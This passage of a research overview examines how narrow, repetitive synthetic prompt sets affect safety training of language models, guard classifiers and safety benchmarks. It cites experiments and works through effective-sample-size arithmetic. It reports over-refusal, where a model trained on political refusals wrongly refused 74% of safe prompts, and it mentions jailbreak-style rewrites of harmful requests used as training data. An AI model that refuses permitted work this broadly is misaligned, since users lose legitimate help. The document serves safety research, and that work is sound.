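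Verbalized Sampling can add scenarios within a batch, and perhaps subtypes if the request is broad. But if each batch is a separate call, hundreds of batches can repeat the same range of fraud prompts. Quality can also fall with weaker generators. With GPT-4.1-Mini, for example, the average quality score for poems fell from 61.1 to 56.5.

### Personas and scenarios

A persona specifies whom the generator should write as. A bookkeeper, a landlord and a student would plausibly ask about different frauds, in different situations and with different vocabulary. Personas can therefore affect all three levels of collapse, but their effect on subtypes is indirect. If none of the listed personas has a reason to ask about market manipulation, that subtype may remain missing.

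Keeping one persona throughout a session made the ideas less varied in the experiment by Deng and colleagues, so writing a few prompts from each of many personas should work better than writing a long batch from one. Lingo and Chhajer's direction to imagine what people from unrelated industries would design resembles a temporary persona. The program accepted 97.2% of the ideas from batches with this direction, the second-highest rate of the four directions.

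Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Mode Collapse* that a hand-written list of personas limits variety to what its designer anticipated. They add that scenarios can vary the topics of generated conversations but leave the underlying patterns collapsed.

Asthana and colleagues found some support for this in experiments with tutoring conversations. They labelled each turn by what the speaker was doing, such as explaining or asking a question, and measured how far the order of these moves differed from real conversations. Conversations that a model wrote from realistic scenarios scored 0.367, compared with 0.063 for real conversations. When a separate model trained on real tutoring sessions planned the moves first, the score fell to 0.145. The comparison somewhat favours the planning method, because they scored the planned moves without checking that the finished text followed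 them.

The remedy also needs real data. The tutoring experiment used 2,500 training conversations, and a developer rarely has that many real unsafe requests of one subtype. A single prompt has no sequence of moves to plan, but the warning about scenarios still applies, since a bookkeeper, a landlord and a student could all end up asking for the same fake invoice.

### Copying the style of real prompts

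*HaloGuard 1.0* describes style anchoring, a remedy for uniform phrasing. Its developers collected prompts from real users and existing safety datasets and indexed them by keyword. Before writing a new prompt, the generator receives one of these as an example to follow for length, tone and vocabulary. The new prompt's subject comes from the taxonomy, so style anchoring isn't meant to add subtypes.

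The generator writes the harmful and harmless prompts in each pair in one call, using the same borrowed style. This keeps a guard model from learning to treat artificial phrasing as a sign of harm, which it could do if only the harmless prompts sounded like real users.

The pipeline also controls length. Generators tend to write prompts about one length band longer than requested, so the developers set the targets lower and kept very short prompts from being expanded. They then had a model rewrite some prompts to sound less machine-written. Translation could undo this work, because models tend to turn slang and fragments into formal sentences, so the translating model has to name the original's tone before it translates and then keep to it.

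The developers limited how often the generator could draw on the largest collections so that no single source would set the style of the whole dataset. But some sources contain synthetic text. The largest, WildGuard's data, has 49,550 prompts, many of them written by GPT-4. Copying these sources could pass on another generator's habits along with the style of real users.

HaloGuard's benchmark scores can't isolate the effect of either style anchoring or the taxonomy. To test style anchoring separately, a developer could generate prompts for the same subtypes with and without borrowed styles and compare both sets with real traffic. The comparison should include rare subtypes, where the index may return only a few suitable examples and the generator could copy the same ones repeatedly.

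## Do narrow prompt sets make models or safety tests worse?

Narrow prompt sets probably make both models and safety tests worse, but how much they harm training is uncertain. Models trained on more varied prompts have usually turned out safer. However, most experiments changed several properties of the data at once, and none of those described below varied only the number of subtypes in a harm category. The harm to tests is clearer, because basic statistics show that repeated prompts make a score less precise and missing subtypes can make it wrong.

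### Prompts that fill named gaps

*Data Advisor* (2024) was an early attempt to measure how a broader range of safety prompts affects a trained model. A language model summarizes the dataset and updates the summary after each round. It then identifies a gap, such as a lack of prompts about cyberbullying, and has the generator write the next prompts to fill it. The paper compares this method with a version of Self-Instruct that shows the generator examples from the growing dataset but no summary.

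Each method produced 10,000 prompts. The researchers paired them with safe answers, added 9,000 ordinary instructions, and trained three 7-billion-parameter models. They tested the models on harmful questions from BeaverTails and from CatQA, a set of 550 questions spread evenly over 11 harm categories with five subcategories each. The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

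| Test | Safe answers before training | Gain with Self-Instruct | Gain with Data Advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatQA | 26.4% to 47.3% | 41.5 | 51.6 |
| BeaverTails | 50.7% to 57.0% | 26.7 | 31.3 |

Data Advisor led by 10.1 points on CatQA and 4.6 on BeaverTails. Its prompts were also much less repetitive, with 91.8% of their 8-word sequences distinct, compared with at most 42% for Self-Instruct.

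The comparison doesn't show which difference between the datasets made the models safer. Data Advisor's prompts varied more in wording and were meant to cover more kinds of harm, and either could have helped. The amount of repeated text in the Self-Instruct set also suggests that it contained far fewer than 10,000 different requests. The researchers could have separated these effects by removing the near-duplicates from that set and topping it up to 10,000. The two methods also showed the generator different numbers of examples, three for Data Advisor and five for Self-Instruct.

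Data Advisor did as well as Self-Instruct or better in every CatQA category, with the largest lead, 24 points, in economic harm. Filling gaps alone should have helped mainly in the categories that Self-Instruct had neglected, so this pattern suggests that a more general improvement, such as less repetition, produced at least part of the gain.

### Wording and kinds of harm, tested separately

Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating these effects in *TRIDENT*. Their pipeline invents scenarios and personas for 14 broad kinds of harm and writes requests in each persona's voice. For a second version of the dataset, they rewrote many of the requests using known techniques for evading safeguards.

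They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the second version and, separately, on six other datasets, all cut to 3,000 prompts. Averaged over seven tests, 7.3% of the answers were extremely harmful after training on TRIDENT, compared with 10.4% for the best of the other datasets. But three of the tests favoured TRIDENT, because one consisted of its own prompts and two used evasion techniques that also appear in its training data. A fourth drew on four of the competing datasets. On the remaining three tests, TRIDENT's lead was small, at 6.3% compared with 7.3%.

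AttaQ, a competing set of harmful questions by Kour and colleagues, also did well without an even mix of harms. Wu and colleagues sorted the prompts in seven datasets into 100 kinds of malicious intent. AttaQ had the lowest entropy, equivalent to about 34 equally common kinds, compared with about 74 for the original TRIDENT set. Yet the model trained on AttaQ gave slightly fewer extremely harmful answers than the TRIDENT model on two of the three remaining tests (1% against 2%, and 7% against 9%). It did worse on the third, a Chinese safety test (16% against 8%).

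In the more informative experiments, Wu and colleagues altered TRIDENT's own data. They had a model rewrite the prompts in simpler vocabulary to reduce the variety of wording while keeping the harmful intent. They made a second set from the prompts that overlapped most in wording. Both sets had 3,000 prompts, like the original sample.

| Training data | Extremely harmful answers (average of seven tests) |
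|---|---|
| None | 26.9% |
| Prompts with the most similar wording | 19.1% |
| Prompts rewritten in simpler words | 19.0% |
| Original prompts | 12.3% |

This is good evidence that varied wording helps, since the rewritten prompts should cover the same kinds of harm as before. The set with the most similar wording provides less clear evidence, because prompts that share words often share a subject too. Simpler vocabulary may also have made the rewritten prompts less like those in the tests.

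Wu and colleagues then compared training on two of the 14 kinds of harm with training on all 14. Both made the model safer overall. The model trained on two kinds did slightly better on those two and worse on the others, so the benefit extended only partly to kinds of harm it hadn't seen. The description of the experiment doesn't give the sizes of the two training sets. The experiment also left out whole categories, and leaving out subtypes within a category could have a smaller effect.

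### Typical examples help at first

An experiment with small safety datasets gives indirect evidence about the effects of narrow prompts within a harm category. Training on ordinary instructions can erode a model's earlier safety training, and developers can limit the damage by mixing in safety examples. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) tested which safety examples work best. They added between 50 and 1,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions and trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the mix.

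The table compares three ways of choosing from the same pool of 2,483 examples. The first draws at random from the whole pool. The second draws equally from each harm category, and the third takes the most typical examples in each category, those with embeddings closest to the category's average. The harm score runs from 0 (harmless) to 4, and was 2.37 without safety examples.

| Examples added | Random | Balanced by category | Most typical in each category |
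|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.23 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 350 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Balancing the categories helped most at 150 examples and made no difference at 500. A random sample of 500 probably includes plenty of examples from most categories anyway. Adding examples mattered more than balancing the categories, since 250 random examples gave a much lower score than 150 balanced ones.

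Comparing the last two columns comes closer to testing mode collapse within categories, because both methods balance the categories but the third picks examples that are close together within each one. These typical examples were better up to 150 and worse from 250 onwards. A few clear cases may quickly teach a model the main idea of a category, and similar ones may then add little. If so, narrowness would do the most harm in the large datasets that developers use generators to produce.

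However, the differences are small. Pham and colleagues ran the typical selection only once at each size because it always picks the same examples, so its scores have no error range. Typical examples may also differ from others in length or clarity, and examples close to the average may still cover many subtypes.

### Does variety make better classifiers?

Guard models also learn from examples, and *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* tested how diversity affects training data for similar detectors. Activation steering adds a vector to a model's internal activations as it writes, which pushes the text towards a target such as toxicity. The study used it to generate answers, rather than prompts, that were toxic, sycophantic, hallucinated or unfaithful to a source document.

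The researchers replaced the bad answers in existing training data with generated ones, trained a detector on the modified data, and tested it on real answers. Only 41 of 136 steering configurations produced a better detector than prompting a model to write bad answers, and none of those 41 involved toxicity.

Stronger steering brought the answers closer to the target but usually made the dataset more repetitive. As a result, detectors tended to perform worse when the answers hit the target better, with correlations of −0.41 for sycophancy and −0.57 for unfaithfulness. The most consistent predictor of detector performance was a score that combined success at hitting the target, coherence and diversity.

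Adding diversity to the score made only a modest difference. For unfaithfulness, the score's correlation with detector performance rose from −0.05 with success and coherence to between 0.10 and 0.27 with diversity added. With 28 detectors per type of bad answer, even 0.27 could be chance, and coherence alone had a correlation of 0.60. In another 24 runs, which steered a single layer of the model, the combined score correlated more strongly, at 0.62 to 0.65. The diversity measures reflect wording, so these results support checking for repetition but don't show whether a detector needs more subtypes.

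*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) reports that adding varied generated prompts significantly improved classifiers of harmful text. But each stage of the pipeline also enlarged the training set, so the improvement could have come from having more data. Lingo and Chhajer's study doesn't settle the question either, because it tested each small classifier on data from the same source as its training data.

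### When more diversity doesn't help

Research on ordinary fine-tuning gives mixed results. *From Macro to Micro* (2025) fixed the dataset size, for example at 10,000 examples, and tried six ways of controlling diversity. Models performed better as the instructions became more diverse, but performance correlated even more strongly with the variety of words in the answers. This could matter for refusal training, where a developer may pair thousands of different requests with nearly identical refusals.

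Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, varied the number of topics at a fixed dataset size, although their data were short stories. They had a generator write 30,000 stories from topic lists of different lengths and trained three models on each set. The models got better at predicting real stories as the number of topics grew, but all did worse than models trained on real stories, even when the generated stories were more diverse. The more diverse sets were also less like real stories overall, so the number of topics wasn't the only thing that changed.

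Zhu and colleagues' second task was answering questions about long texts. They controlled diversity by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. In tests with several dataset sizes, the smallest model, with 124 million parameters, got worse as diversity increased. A model with 1 billion parameters improved at first and then declined. They suggest that small models struggle to fit varied data. Some guard models are small too, so the most varied dataset may not always produce the best guard model.

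*Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) compared methods for choosing training examples from a larger pool. Selecting for coverage beat random selection on data from many domains, but random selection was about as good on a single domain. Coverage can still matter inside one harm category, because a random sample covers a domain well only if the pool does. A random sample from a collapsed pool of fraud prompts, for example, would still be mostly phishing.

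A dataset's usefulness depends on more than its diversity. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) describes a selection method that scores examples by how much they help a model answer other questions. Without its two diversity steps, the method performed worse, but the examples it selected still produced better models than the full dataset did.

### Can refusal spread from a few subtypes?

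A model may not need to see every subtype in training. If it learns from phishing prompts that it should refuse to help deceive people for money, it might also refuse a request about invoice fraud. Several experiments support some version of this argument.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests about political persuasion. Although the training prompts covered only politics, the model's rate of unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 2% to 74%. Much of the drop in unsafe answers may therefore come from refusing anything that sounds risky rather than from understanding harm.

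Harmless examples can reduce wrongful refusals. In a separate comparison, when López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless requests that closely resembled the harmful ones, wrongful refusals on similar new requests fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while correct refusals fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%. A set of harmful prompts that covers every subtype could still produce a poor assistant if the harmless prompts are narrow.

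Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller dataset in *Safety at One Shot*. They took chat models that already had safety training, undid much of it by training on harmful examples, and then trained each model on one refusal. This brought the rate of harmful answers back to its original level or below. For a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the rate rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after the harmful training, then fell to 0% after training on the single refusal.

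The choice of example still mattered. In a test on a damaged Llama 2 model, the rate fell from 95.2% to 3.0% with a refusal about fraud, but only to 16.4% with one about malware. Two refusals of more general requests brought it to 0%. Zhang, He and colleagues also found that different refusals push a model's parameters in similar directions, which helps explain why one can be enough. However, the experiment restored behaviour that the models had learned from much larger datasets, so it doesn't show that one example, or one subtype, could teach refusal in the first place.

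Small datasets can also work well on models with weaker safety behaviour. Wang, Tu and colleagues report that five training passes over STAR-1's 1,000 examples raised the average share of safe answers from 55.7% to 94.6% in a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters. Those examples came from 18 sources and eight harm categories, so the result does not show that a narrow dataset would work.

In other experiments, refusal training on one type of harm carried over unevenly to other requests. In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model that locates things in images was trained to refuse using only requests involving social bias. It then refused 78.5% of directly harmful requests in one test but only 25.6% in another test set not used in training. But *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) found that a method for filtering harmful material out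 of training data still worked well on privacy violations when the models guiding the filter had seen no examples of them.

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, offer a possible explanation for partial transfer. They measured how internal activations in three models differ between harmful requests and similar harmless ones. Part of the difference was common to all 11 harm categories they studied, and part was specific to each. They then added each category's specific part to the activations for harmless requests. This often made the models judge the requests harmful for some categories, such as hate and adult content, but had little effect for others.

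Recognising harm didn't always lead to refusal. In a Qwen model, adding the signal specific to hate raised the rate of "harmful" judgements by 60.6 percentage points but made the model refuse only 1% of requests. Training on a few categories could strengthen the shared signal and leave the specific ones weak, though Park and colleagues didn't test this.

These experiments mostly test transfer between broad categories. Transfer between subtypes of fraud should be easier because they have more in common. Transfer may be least reliable when a harmful request looks like ordinary work. For example, a request for a fake supplier's invoice can look much more like normal office correspondence than a request for a phishing email does.

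### Repeated prompts make a test less precise

A test score estimates how often a model would fail on a wider range of requests. Near-duplicate prompts make this estimate less precise than the same number of distinct prompts would, because a model that fails on one version of a request will probably fail on the others.

Suppose a fraud test has 1,000 prompts in 50 groups of 20, and each group repeats one request with small changes. The within-group correlation, ρ, measures how closely the results in a group agree. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the model always passes or fails a whole group together. For n prompts in groups of m:

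effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ at 0.5, the effective number of prompts is 1,000 / 10.5, or about 95. If the model fails on 10% of the prompts, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / n), where n is the effective number of prompts. This is 3.1 percentage points for an n of 95, compared with 0.9 if all 1,000 prompts were independent. The 95% range for the true failure rate is then roughly 4% to 16%, instead of 8% to 12%.

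| Test set (ρ = 0.5) | Effective number | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts in 50 groups of 20 | 95 | 3.1 points |
| 10,000 prompts in 50 groups of 200 | about 100 | 3.0 points |
| 1,000 prompts in 500 groups of 2 | 667 | 1.2 points |
| 1,000 independent prompts | 1,000 | 0.9 points |

Spreading the same number of prompts across 500 different requests instead of 50 cuts the error by more than half, while writing ten times as many prompts about the original 50 hardly reduces it.

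The lost precision can affect decisions. Suppose a developer tests two versions of a model on separate sets like the one in the top row, and the versions fail on 10% and 14% of the prompts. If all the prompts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points, and the 4-point gap would be convincing. With the repetition, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Testing both versions on the same prompts usually gives a more precise comparison, because an unusually hard group affects both.

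A developer has to estimate ρ from the model's results, because the cosine similarity of two prompts doesn't show whether the model treats them alike. They can group the near-duplicates first, then calculate how closely the results within each group agree. Real groups also differ in size, which usually lowers the effective number further. AdvBench probably has this problem, because many of its instructions closely match another one.

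The calculation treats the 50 requests as a sample from a larger range of possible fraud requests. If a developer cares only about those 50, 20 versions of each are useful because they show how reliably the model handles small changes in wording.

### A missing subtype can make the score wrong

A standard error accounts for chance in which prompts ended up in the test, but not for a subtype that had no chance of being included. Suppose a test covers the subtypes that make up 90% of real fraud requests, and the model fails on 4% of these. The other 10% of requests belong to subtypes that the test lacks, and the model fails on 40% of them. The overall failure rate is:

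0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 40% = 7.6%

The test result would be about 4%. With 100,000 independent prompts, its 95% range would be 3.9% to 4.1%, still far from the true 7.6%. More prompts from the same generator would only narrow the range around the wrong number. If the model handled the missing subtypes unusually well, the test would instead make it look less safe than it is.

The risk is greater if a developer uses the same generator for training and testing, because both sets are then likely to lack the same subtypes. A model trained mostly on phishing prompts would be tested mostly on phishing, and its high score would not measure how it handles invoice fraud. The TRIDENT comparison shows how this could also happen between categories. The model trained on two kinds of harm did slightly better on those two than the model trained on all 14, so a test limited to those two would have given a higher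 score to the model that was less safe on other harms.

### Should common misuse get more weight?

Even if some subtypes are missing, a developer with a limited budget might reasonably concentrate on the most common misuse. Suppose a service receives a million fraud requests, of which 950,000 are about phishing and 1,000 involve a rare scheme. Reducing the failure rate on phishing by one percentage point prevents 9,500 harmful answers. Eliminating every failure on the rare scheme prevents at most 1,000. On these numbers, phishing should come first unless a harmful answer about the rare scheme does at least 9.5 times as much damage as one about phishing.

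It could do far more damage than that in some categories, such as biological weapons, which AdvBench omits. Past frequencies can also be a poor guide to future ones, because people who want to misuse a model can switch to whichever subtype it handles worst.

Giving common misuse more weight also doesn't justify leaving out rare subtypes. A developer can test every subtype and reweight the results afterwards, as in the fraud-tree example, but can't do this for a subtype that had no prompts.
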